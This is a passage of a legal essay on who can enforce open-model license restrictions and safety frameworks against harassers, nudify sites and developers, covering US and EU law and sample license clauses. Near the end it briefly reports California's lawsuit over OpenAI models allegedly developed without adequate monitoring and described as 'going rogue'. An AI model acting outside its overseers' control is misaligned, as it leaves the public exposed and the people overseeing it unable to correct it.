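The developer could blame the harasser. In a California negligence case, each defendant pays for distress only in proportion to its share of the fault. If a jury put 95% of the blame on the harasser and the rest on the developer, the developer would owe 5% of the distress damages, and the victim might never collect the other 95%. A California law that took effect in 2026 stops AI companies from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still blame a person.

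OpenAI's terms also helped it defeat a claimant who had never agreed to them. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false statement that he had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. One was that OpenAI had warned users, in its terms and on screen, that answers could be wrong, so a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the statement as fact.

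The journalist had used ChatGPT himself and knew about the warnings. People who read the harasser's posts would have seen no warning from the developer, so the ruling wouldn't help the developer much in the five-party case.

### When Section 230 bars a claim

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of information someone else provided. If the harasser posts his abuse on a social network, the victim usually cannot sue the network for leaving it up. A claim based on the company's own promise can survive, as it did for the woman Yahoo had promised to help.

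The Ninth Circuit extended that reasoning from a personal promise to standard terms in *Calise v. Meta* (2024). Facebook users who had lost money to fraudulent ads alleged that Meta had promised in its terms of service to take action against harmful conduct. The court held that Section 230 didn't bar their contract claims, because the duty they wanted to enforce came from Meta's agreement with them and not from its role as a publisher. Section 230 did bar other claims, including negligence, which would have made Meta responsible for policing other people's ads even if it had never promised to do so.

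*Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), decided two months later, concerned harassment on YOLO, an anonymous messaging app that told users it would ban harassers and reveal their identities. Users who had received abuse, and the estate of a teenager who killed himself after receiving it, said that YOLO did neither. The Ninth Circuit allowed claims that YOLO had misrepresented what it would do, but held that Section 230 barred claims that the app's anonymity made it a defective product.

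Section 230 is therefore a serious obstacle to a claim that a company should have screened what others posted, but a smaller one if the company said it would. The claimant still needs a promise definite enough to enforce, and *Calise* didn't decide whether Meta had made or broken one. Model licenses contain almost no promises by the developer, so a claim that the developer broke one would usually fail even without Section 230.

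It isn't clear that Section 230 would protect a model developer from other claims. It doesn't cover information that a company helped to create, and a developer's training shapes what its model writes. The developer would argue that the harasser chose the words of his requests and decided to post the results. Running the weights on his own computer is also very different from using the online services that Congress had in mind in 1996.

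### Nonprofits in federal and state court

The nonprofit's only loss is staff time, and in federal court that is unlikely to be enough.

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. They argued that the rules had forced them to spend money on studies and public campaigns. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and advocating against a defendant's actions. It distinguished a 1982 case in which a landlord had lied about vacant apartments to people working with a housing group, because the lies had directly interfered with the group's counseling service.

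A nonprofit that studies abuse closely resembles the medical associations the Court described, which weakens its argument for suing on its own behalf. A group that runs a helpline for victims has a slightly better argument, because a flood of fake images could disrupt its services, but the Court warned against extending the 1982 case. Either group could sue on behalf of a member whom the harasser had targeted, but it could generally seek only an order against him, because damages depend on what each victim suffered.

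California's courts aren't bound by the federal injury rule. The state's Unfair Competition Law, in section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Since 2004, private claimants under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice.

The California Supreme Court interpreted that requirement broadly in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, accused the insurer Aetna of punishing doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent more than 200 hours investigating the issue and advising members. The court held that staff time can count as lost money or property if an organization spends it responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, but not if it spends the time preparing the lawsuit.

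The nonprofit could probably meet this test if it had studied online abuse before the case began and had investigated the posts as part of that work. The law suits a case against a company that sells fake nudes much better than one against a man who harasses someone from home, because he isn't engaged in a business practice. Even when the defendant is a company, breaching a license isn't automatically unfair competition. The nonprofit could ask a court to order the company selling fake nudes to stop, but it couldn't collect damages or civil penalties.

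The defendant might move such a case to federal court, where the nonprofit would again need an injury that meets the federal standing requirement. If it had none, the federal court would normally have to send the case back to state court.

### San Francisco's suit against nudification sites

Public authorities don't have to show an injury of their own. California lets its Attorney General and certain local prosecutors sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney used this power to sue the operators of 16 popular "nudify" sites.

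The city relied on the law's ban on "unlawful" business practices, which let it base its claim on violations of other statutes. The amended complaint lists California and federal laws on intimate images and, for six of the ten named defendants, laws on obscenity and child sexual abuse material. The city accuses the operators of breaking these laws themselves or helping customers break them. It asked for $2,500 per violation and an order closing the sites.

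It also used the sites' own rules against them. Several claimed to require the consent of the person in the photograph, but according to the San Francisco City Attorney, they accepted any image without checking, and some advertised that customers could see "anyone" naked. The consent rule gave these businesses little protection because they invited people to ignore it.

The complaint traces the sites' technology to open-source image models that people had retrained to produce pornography, but it names no model developer as a defendant. The city didn't need to rely on a model license to sue, because it alleged that the operators had broken laws that applied to them directly.

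By June 2025 the suit had produced its first judgment. Briver, a company registered in New Mexico, accepted a permanent ban on operating such sites and agreed to pay $100,000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Ten sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California, partly because some companies that register website names cooperated.

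In February 2026, Chiu told Mantzarlis that the city had served eight defendants and settled with two, Briver and Richard Tang of Illinois. It expected default judgments against three companies registered in Britain and Estonia, and was still trying to serve a defendant in China. The number of closed sites had risen only to 11.

Both settlements were with Americans, which supports a warning from Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University, reported when the case began, that it would be hard to bring foreign defendants to justice (Fortune, 2024). She also thought that if those defendants ignored the case, the city could win by default and close their sites through orders affecting website registrars, hosts and payment companies. The city has asked for such orders, and wants them to cover login providers too. Several of the sites let customers sign in with a Google account.

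Eleven sites is a modest result after a year and a half, though it is more than any developer is known to have achieved in court with a license. The city warned that operators who had gone offline were likely to reopen or start new sites. The 2025 amendment to section 1708.86 has since made such cases easier in California by letting public prosecutors enforce the section directly and extending it to companies that keep supplying services to a nudification site after receiving evidence of what it does.

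### Deception claims over unenforced terms

A public authority could also sue a developer that advertises its terms as protection but never enforces them. Federal law lets the FTC act against deceptive business practices, and California's Unfair Competition Law also prohibits them. The authority would have to identify a statement that was likely to mislead people about something important to them.

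The company behind the anonymous messaging app NGL made such a statement when it told users that artificial intelligence filtered out cyberbullying and other harmful messages. In July 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney accused the company of making false claims about this system and of marketing the app to children. The company agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18.

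A list of forbidden uses is different because it restricts what users may do but includes no statement that the developer will stop them. Most public statements about these lists are similarly careful. Henderson and Lemley report that a federal agency asked in 2024 about the risks that open models pose to people's rights in areas such as health care and housing. Meta answered in part that its Llama 2 policy "prohibits specific high risk use cases". That was true, and Meta said it to a government agency, not in advertising to customers.

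A developer would take more risk if it told business customers that it investigated every report, or that it terminated the license of anyone who misused the model, because an authority could compare those claims with the company's records. The developer can most easily protect itself by saying nothing about enforcement, as most of the developers in the 2023 Stanford review did. Deception law does not require a developer to enforce its terms if it has made no claims about enforcing them.

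Private claimants would have more trouble because the Unfair Competition Law requires them to have lost money through the deception, and people who download a free model usually pay nothing. A company that chose a paid service because of the maker's claims about enforcement would have a stronger claim than the victim, who never relied on those claims.

### The California AI Transparency Act

California has gone further and written license terms into law, though only for one purpose. The California AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires companies to put a hidden marker in images, video and audio that their AI systems create. The marker shows which system made the content and when. Because companies license their systems to others, the legislature needed a rule for licensees who switch the marker off.

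As first enacted, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) made providers "require by contract" that licensees keep the marker working. If a provider knew that a licensee had disabled the marker, the provider had to revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. Lawmakers later postponed the law's start from January to August 2, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

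The 96-hour revocation rule lasted less than two months. On September 30, 2026, California enacted SB 1000, an amendment that took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced the rules on revoking licenses with a process of notices and reports.

| | From August 2, 2026 | Since September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
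| Providers covered | Those whose system has over one million monthly users and is publicly accessible in California | Anyone who produces a system publicly accessible in California |
| When licensing the system | Require the licensee by contract to keep the marker working | Notify the licensee of its duties under the Act |
| When the provider knows that a licensee's changes break the rules | Revoke the license within 96 hours | Within 72 hours, terminate the licensee's permission or notify it of the breach |
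| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system once the provider revokes the license | Within 96 hours of a notice, fix the system or stop using it, and report back |
| If the licensee doesn't comply | Public authorities can seek an injunction | The provider must report a licensee that sends no report, or says it did neither, to the Attorney General |

The new process suits open-weight models better. A developer that had used OpenRAIL-M, whose copyright grant is irrevocable, would have struggled to revoke a license within 96 hours. It can now send a notice instead, and the statute requires the licensee to respond. This duty doesn't depend on whether copyright covers the weights or whether the licensee agreed to the terms.

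But the duty to act applies only when the provider knows that an "identifiable" licensee has made the change, and providers don't have to monitor or investigate how licensees use their systems. A developer usually can't identify someone who downloaded its weights from a mirror. The rule will work better against a company like OtherCorp, which publishes its version under its own name. OtherCorp may also count as a provider now that the Act has no minimum number of users.

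Victims and nonprofits can't sue under the Act. When it took effect, the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel could seek $5,000 per violation from a provider, and Morgan Lewis notes that each day counted as a separate violation. According to TechInformed, the same officials could seek an injunction and legal fees against a licensee that kept using a system after losing its license. SB 1000 added a $50,000 penalty for providers that falsely claim a temporary exemption for assistive technology.

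A nonprofit might try to get around this through the Unfair Competition Law. California courts have let private claimants use that law to challenge violations of statutes they couldn't enforce directly. The nonprofit would need the kind of loss the doctors' association had in the Aetna case. The provider would reply that the legislature had deliberately left enforcement to public officials.

The Act wouldn't help the victim in the five-party case, because it doesn't cover text. For images, it requires a marker but doesn't forbid harassment. If the marker survived, it could show which system made a fake nude, which Chiu said victims usually can't find out. From January 2027, sites that offer AI systems for download or use may not knowingly offer ones that don't add the marker.

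Henderson and Lemley cite the original Act as an example of lawmakers putting too much faith in license terms. They would prefer statutes that distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones and restrict the bad ones directly. SB 1000 partly does this by imposing duties on licensees by law and giving the Attorney General reports to act on.

California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner, also lets people sue, according to the privacy group EPIC. Under a 2026 law, SB 1119, a child who suffers actual harm from a violation involving such a chatbot can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) found that every other bill it reviewed from the session left enforcement to public authorities. A family suing under either chatbot law doesn't need to prove that anyone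 accepted a license.

### European Union rules and collective actions

The EU's AI Act treats an acceptable use policy mainly as information. Developers of general-purpose models must include the policy in the technical records they keep for regulators and in the documents they give to companies that build on the model. The European Commission can fine a developer that doesn't do this up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act doesn't make it an offense for a user to break the policy, and doesn't require the developer to sue anyone who does.

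Models under a free and open-source license are exempt from these document duties unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Behavioral terms make it harder to tell which licenses qualify as free and open-source. The Commission's 2025 guidelines allow reasonable restrictions aimed at serious risks to safety or fundamental rights, but not a limit based on the number of users. The Llama license's 700-million-user limit would therefore be a bigger problem for Meta than its ban on harassment.

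One part of the Act gives a use restriction direct legal effect. If a company changes an AI system so that it becomes high-risk, for example by using it to screen job applicants, that company takes over the legal duties of the system's provider. The original provider must normally help by handing over documents, unless it clearly stated that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The restriction protects the original provider but gives nothing to people harmed by the system.

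European nonprofits can have an easier route to court than American ones. The Representative Actions Directive lets organizations approved by a member state sue businesses that harm consumers by breaking certain EU laws, which now include the AI Act. To get an order stopping the violation, the organization doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the business was careless.

This would remove the nonprofit's injury problem but not its other difficulties. The directive covers breaches of EU law by businesses, so the nonprofit couldn't use it to enforce a license or to sue a private harasser. It could take action against a developer that broke a duty under the AI Act if the breach harmed consumers, but a victim who never used the model may not count as a consumer.

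She might have a stronger claim under the EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product and cover medically recognized psychological harm. A company can't use its terms to exclude this liability. But the rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer project that gives its model away would therefore probably be safe from a claim, while a company that releases weights to support its business might not be.

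## Drafting licenses that others can enforce, and the value of safety commitments

BigScience, Meta and Google gave outsiders no express right to enforce their licenses, but a licensor that wants victims or nonprofits to be able to sue can add one. It can make them beneficiaries of the user's promise, have the user make the promise to them directly, or transfer the copyright to an organization that will enforce it. It can also send disputes to an arbitrator. Most of these options still require proof that the person being sued accepted the license. A copyright claim doesn't require that proof, but it is only as strong as the copyright in the weights.

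### Letting the victim sue

The simplest change is to state whom a ban protects and what that person may do about a breach:

> Licensee promises not to use the Model to harass any person. The parties intend this promise to benefit each person whom Licensee targets, and that person may sue Licensee for an injunction.

In California, this wording would overcome most objections to a victim's suit under *Goonewardene*, because it states the purpose of the ban and shows that the parties expected victims to sue. It should also satisfy the English statute, because it describes the people it protects. The word "targets" excludes people such as a restaurant owner who dislikes an honest review.

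The clause is weakest when someone redistributes the model. Under a flow-down clause like OpenRAIL-M's, OtherCorp could keep the ban and leave out the victim's right to enforce it. To prevent this, the licensor would have to require distributors to copy both. The license should also provide that no later waiver affects anyone who has already been harassed.

Ethical Source's *Hippocratic License v3.0* (2021) is a software license that already gives victims a right to sue. It bans a long list of human rights abuses, from forced labor to discrimination. A licensee accepts a duty of care toward "Supply Chain Impacted Parties". If it breaks the ethical rules and harms one of these parties, that party may sue it for negligence and may also ask for an injunction or specific performance. A licensee notified of a violation has 30 days to fix it before losing its rights in the software.

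The license would help a factory worker more than the victim in the five-party case. It defines a supply chain as the steps in producing or distributing something the licensee offers, and a man who sends abuse from home isn't offering anything. One sentence extends the duty to "individuals and communities impacted by violations", which helps the victim, but another excludes what people do outside their jobs. The license also has no general ban on harassment, so she would have to argue that the posts were degrading treatment or an arbitrary interference with her privacy.

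This license covers "any copyrighted work" by the licensor, so it may not cover a model's weights if copyright doesn't protect them. It is also uncertain whether private parties can create a negligence claim by agreement. A court might treat the duty as one the licensee voluntarily assumed, or treat the whole clause as an ordinary contract promise to a beneficiary.

No victim is publicly known to have used the right to sue. The Organization for Ethical Source, which created the license with the nonprofit Corporate Accountability Lab, says the license is enforceable but acknowledges that no court has tested it. The Lab offers adopters free legal advice but not representation in lawsuits. Some programmers have adopted the license. NuGet's *Qib 0.0.5-beta License Info* shows the version 3.0 wording on a small software package, and Third Bit's *License* applies a Hippocratic License to the site's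 software. The best-known adopter, the testing tool vcr, switched to version 2.0 when more than 15,000 other projects depended on the tool.

### Naming a nonprofit and transferring claims

Most victims won't have the money or the evidence to sue. A licensor could therefore name an organization to act for them:

> Licensee makes the promises in section 5 to Licensor and to [Nonprofit]. Either may enforce them.

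This makes the nonprofit a direct recipient of the promise, so it wouldn't have to prove that the parties meant to benefit it, which was its main difficulty as an outsider. It could also build expertise that no single victim has, and companies would know whom to ask about an unclear term.

But the nonprofit would still have lost almost nothing when the harasser broke his promise. It could ask a state court for an injunction, arguing that money can't make up for the breach, but a judge might doubt that the breach had harmed it. To avoid that doubt, the license could set a sum owed for each breach. California courts enforce such sums in most commercial contracts unless the amount was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it, and are stricter with contracts for consumer goods and services. But paying the enforcer a fixed sum would also reward campaigns like the one Patrick McHardy ran in Germany.

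A licensor that has already published its license could instead assign a claim to the nonprofit after a breach. In 2008 the US Supreme Court allowed billing firms to sue on claims that payphone operators had assigned to them, even though the firms had promised to hand over whatever they won. The nonprofit could therefore sue in federal court on an assigned claim, but only if the original owner had a good claim. The developer's claim against the harasser is usually worth very little. The victim's losses are larger, but California doesn't let people assign claims for purely personal injuries such as emotional distress or damage to reputation. The victim can assign a claim for breach of contract, if the license gives her one.

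### Giving a steward the copyright

Copyright claims follow a stricter rule. Nancey Silvers wrote a television film as a hired writer, so the production company owned the copyright. The company transferred to her its claims against Sony over a similar film, *Stepmom*, but kept the copyright. In Silvers v. Sony Pictures (2005), the Ninth Circuit held that she couldn't sue. The Copyright Act lets the owner of an exclusive right sue for infringement, and the court read it to exclude anyone who holds only the right to sue.

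Righthaven, a company that existed to sue people who reposted newspaper articles, tried to solve this problem by having the publisher of the *Las Vegas Review-Journal* sign documents that made Righthaven the owner of the copyrights. A separate agreement left the publisher with the sole right to use and license the articles. In Righthaven v. Hoehn (2013), a case about an article that a man had pasted into an online forum, the Ninth Circuit held that Righthaven had no standing because, despite those documents, it could do nothing with the copyrights except sue.

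A developer who wants a nonprofit steward to enforce the copyright must therefore give up some real control:

> Developer transfers to Steward the exclusive right to license others to copy and distribute the Model, together with all claims for past infringement of that right.

The developer can keep permission to use the model itself. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit let a photo agency sue because photographers had made it their exclusive licensing agent, even though they kept some rights in their pictures. But a developer who signs this clause can no longer decide who gets a commercial license. A university lab might accept that, but Meta would have good reason to refuse, because it would have needed the steward's approval to exempt American defense contractors from its military ban. That approval requirement is also a good reason for supporters of the ban to want a steward.

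Free software projects have used stewards for decades. The Free Software Foundation asks contributors to some of its programs to assign their copyrights to it, which avoids the trouble Hellwig had showing which code was his. For a model, a steward would be most useful against a company like OtherCorp that strips out the restrictions. It would do little against the harasser, whose posts don't infringe any copyright in the model.

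### Arbitration and the Bangladesh Accord

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. A license could open that process to people outside the contract:

> A person harmed by a breach of section 5 may take the claim to binding arbitration. Licensee consents to this in advance.

Courts in more than 170 countries must generally enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 treaty, so an award may be more useful than an American judgment when the licensee is abroad. An earlier version of the Hippocratic License used arbitration for certain disputes about human rights, under rules that lawyers had written for claims against businesses. According to the text in ScanCode LicenseDB, the arbitration documents would be public unless both sides agreed otherwise. But the licensee could refuse to take part, and the only consequence would be losing the license.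 That might matter to a company, but it would not matter to a harasser who has the weights on his own computer.

The best evidence that arbitration can work comes from the clothing industry. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with clothing brands, and more than 200 brands eventually joined. The brands agreed to accept independent inspections, require their suppliers to make repairs, and make sure the suppliers could afford them. A dispute went first to a committee of brand and union representatives. Either side could then take it to binding arbitration and enforce the award in the courts of the brand's home country.

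In 2016 the unions brought two cases against brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had failed to make suppliers fix dangerous buildings on time and to help them pay for the work. The arbitrators ruled in 2017 that the cases could go ahead, and both brands settled within months. One agreed to pay $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 for a union fund for workers. The terms of the other settlement and the names of both brands stayed confidential.

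The wider program inspected more than 1,600 factories, which by 2018 had fixed most of the hazards found in the first inspections. The arbitration clause was only one reason. A factory that refused to make repairs could lose every Accord brand as a customer, which probably frightened its owner more than a case in The Hague did. Still, the unions enforced promises that brands had previously made only in their own codes of conduct, like the one that did not protect the workers who sued Wal-Mart.

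The unions could do this because they had signed the Accord themselves and had staff, money and inspection reports. The brands' duties were also specific. For example, a named factory had to install a fire door by a certain date. In an equivalent agreement for AI, companies that host or modify models would promise a nonprofit that they will keep the use restrictions attached and answer reports by a deadline. That could bind OtherCorp, but not the harasser, who would never sign it.

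### Objections to wider enforcement

Letting outsiders sue makes unclear license terms riskier for the companies bound by them. If only the developer can enforce a ban on disparagement, a company can ask the developer what the ban means and expect no lawsuit if it follows the answer. If thousands of strangers can enforce it, the company has to plan for the broadest reading any of them might argue. The Hippocratic License has this problem too, because several of its rules cite treaties written mainly for governments. A judge would have to decide what "arbitrary interference" with someone's correspondence means when a private person commits it. A licensor can reduce the uncertainty by letting outsiders enforce only a few terms with settled meanings, such as a ban on sexual images made without the subject's consent, and reserving the right to enforce the rest for itself.

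Opportunistic suits are a real risk, as McHardy's campaign and Righthaven's more than 200 lawsuits show. Both depended on collecting money from defendants. Limiting outsiders to injunctions removes most of that temptation, but it also makes it harder for an honest victim to find a lawyer. The license could require a losing defendant to pay the victim's legal fees. But California law makes such clauses apply to whichever side wins, so a victim who lost might have to pay the defendant's fees.

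Requiring notice and time to cure before a lawsuit would also discourage ambush suits. This makes sense when a company forgot to include the license text, which it can add in an afternoon. It works poorly for harassment, because the harasser would get a month's warning and can't undo what he has done. A licensor could require notice for distribution mistakes but not for deliberate abuse.

The drafting needs care. Version 2.0 of the Hippocratic License gave licensees 90 days to answer an allegation and another 90 to stop using the software. The licensor could follow this procedure "in its discretion and without obligation", but Mitchell, in *Skimming Hippocratic License Version 2.0* (2020), thought it debatable whether a judge would read the procedure as limiting the licensor's power to terminate.

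Researchers who test whether a model can produce harassment have to try to make it do so, and they might fear lawsuits from more people if others can enforce the license. The harassment clause above avoids most of this problem, because a researcher who keeps the output in the lab doesn't target anyone. Other bans, such as one on removing safety measures, would need an express exception for good-faith research. That exception would also answer Henderson and Lemley's complaint about the existing terms.

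Businesses may avoid a model if outsiders can enforce its license. Plushcap's *Evaluating an ethical license for corporate use*, a summary of a post on the software company Sonar's blog, lists third-party monitoring of legal compliance among the features of Hippocratic License 2.0 that could worry companies. It also predicts that most users of vcr wouldn't notice the license change. Nobody has measured how many users a license loses by letting outsiders enforce it, because so few licenses do. But Google moved Gemma to Apache 2.0 partly to spare developers from restrictive terms, and those developers would worry more about outsiders having a right to sue than they did about the old terms.

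Finally, such a license isn't open source under the standard definition, which rules out discrimination against people, groups or fields of activity. The Organization for Ethical Source accepts this and rejects the idea that unrestricted access to code is always good. The objection that the license isn't open source applies to every license with behavioral terms, and letting victims enforce those terms doesn't make a license any less open.

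### Promises the developer makes

All of these clauses concern what the user promises. A license could also contain promises by the developer about monitoring, answering reports or revoking licenses:

> Licensor will answer every report of harassment within 14 days. If it finds that an identified Licensee broke section 5, it will terminate that Licensee's license. The person who made the report may enforce this paragraph.

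The word "will" matters because it makes the clause a promise. Wal-Mart escaped liability because it had only reserved a right to inspect its suppliers. A victim could enforce this clause without proving that the harasser had accepted any terms, and a court could easily check whether the developer had replied. Terminating the license wouldn't retrieve the weights, but it might persuade a hosting site or an employer to act.

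A developer that gives its model away has little reason to take on this duty. Even the Hippocratic License gives victims no claim against the licensor, who disclaims all liability to "any person or entity". But a business that pays for a hosted model can refuse to sign unless the developer promises to monitor for abuse, and it can sue if the developer breaks that promise.

Many large developers have also published safety frameworks, which describe how they will test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what protections they will apply. A framework on a website is usually not a contract, because the company hasn't offered it to anyone in exchange for something. The company can also rewrite it. A customer can enforce a framework if the company has made it part of their contract. Until states began to legislate, everyone else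 had to rely mainly on the law against deception.

### Safety frameworks under state law

California made these frameworks a legal requirement in September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

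SB 53 also requires every frontier developer to publish any general restrictions on how people may use a new model, so a developer's behavioral terms become part of a legally required report. But the law doesn't require the developer to enforce those terms against users. The framework it requires only has to address catastrophic risk, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth more than $1 billion. It doesn't have to address harms like the harassment of one person.

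New York followed with the RAISE Act. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it has the same thresholds as California's law and much of the same language about frameworks.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
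| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Penalty for breaking one's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Only the Attorney General | The Attorney General |
| Private suits | The penalty section provides for none | The Act expressly creates no right to bring one |

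California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies the penalty only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no report on its model doesn't face it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A California State Assembly analysis shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million late in the process. The Attorney General can ask for more for several violations, but a developer that writes a vague framework will have fewer specific duties to break.

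A nonprofit might try to use California's Unfair Competition Law to seek an injunction, because section 22757.15 reserves only the penalty for the Attorney General. The developer would answer that the legislature wanted one enforcer. New York's wording is less open to dispute. But the text published by the New York State Senate preserves rights under existing law, so a person injured by a model can still sue for negligence. The developer's framework could serve as evidence in that lawsuit, much as a license's list of banned uses could.

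Employees have one private claim under SB 53. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that whistleblowers can sue if a developer violates their rights. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) adds that they can obtain only injunctions and legal fees. The suit protects the employee but doesn't force the company to follow its framework. Protecting whistleblowers still matters because the Attorney General can't easily learn from outside whether a company ran the tests it promised. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed.

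More states are taking this approach, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois among them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check them. They consider the law a first step and want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models. Without that capacity, a public enforcer with the sole power to sue may lack the facts it needs to bring a case.

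California has shown it is willing to sue. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI while investigating incidents involving its models, including one that affected Hugging Face (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on November 16. The California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Barmann describes the case as one about models "going rogue" (*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

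AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also objects to OpenAI's claims about safety. Public nuisance is an old legal theory against conduct that interferes with a whole community's safety or comfort, and it doesn't require a broken promise. The suit therefore tests what a public authority can do about a developer's conduct, whatever the developer's terms or framework contain. In December, Attorney General Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill meant to slow AI development and manage its risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

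### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to hold OpenAI to a much broader promise. He helped found it as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. The founders had written that the technology should benefit the public and that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Musk sued in August 2024, claiming he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its work open source. OpenAI denied that his gifts came with conditions.

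Musk's main claim was breach of a charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose. Until 1964, only the Attorney General could enforce one in California. The state's Supreme Court then extended the right to people with a special interest in the trust, such as trustees. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor also qualifies, and that Musk did even though he had given through intermediary funds (order reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*). She left for trial whether he had attached the conditions he described and when he should have discovered the alleged wrong.

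The trial never settled what OpenAI had promised. On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gives the time limit as three years. The verdict form asked the jurors about the time limits, and they never reached the allegations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

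OpenAI's victory therefore doesn't establish that a founding promise about safety or openness is unenforceable. The January order is one trial judge's ruling and an appeal could change it, but it suggests that a foundation could pay a nonprofit lab to build a model, make the grant conditional on certain safety practices, and sue if the lab ignored them. The foundation would need to put the condition in writing, since Musk had to piece his together from emails and testimony. It would also need to sue soon after learning of a breach.

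Almost no one else can sue this way. Most developers aren't charities, and a member of the public who uses ChatGPT hasn't given OpenAI property for a charitable purpose. Courts limit these suits partly to protect charities from harassment by strangers.

### Statutes or private terms

Henderson and Lemley, who would rather leave such restrictions to legislatures, give three reasons for courts to refuse to enforce many of the existing terms: they discourage good-faith research, limit competition, and let companies control things they don't own. They concede that refusal would leave developers with even fewer ways to stop misuse. They are also concerned about how policymakers use the terms. A 2024 report by a US federal agency raised the possibility that the government could review and approve model licenses before developers release weights. If courts won't enforce those licenses, officials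 would be approving protections that have no legal force.

McDuff and colleagues, the researchers behind the RAIL licenses, accept that government is best placed to deal with a technology in the long run, but argue that licenses are needed in the meantime because AI changes faster than the law. They also argue that some limits depend on the particular model. An error-prone translation system may be fine for a holiday but dangerous in a hospital, and a legislature can't write a rule for every system. Without a suitable license, in their view, a developer may have to choose between releasing a model with no restrictions and not releasing it.

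The argument that licenses can move faster than legislation is somewhat weaker now. Since McDuff and colleagues wrote, Congress has passed the Take It Down Act, three states have regulated frontier models, and California has already rewritten its rule on revoking AI licenses. These laws bind even people who never saw a license. Where a statute covers a harm, a license term banning the same conduct gives victims little additional help.

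The argument about particular models is stronger. A developer knows on the day of release what its translation system gets wrong, and can forbid hospitals to use it for patients. Two of Henderson and Lemley's objections are also much weaker if the license lets the patient enforce that ban. She has no competitor to exclude and gets no control over the model, only a claim against a hospital that used the system on her after its developer had warned that this was unsafe. Negligence law might give her that claim even if the license did not, with the license as her best evidence.
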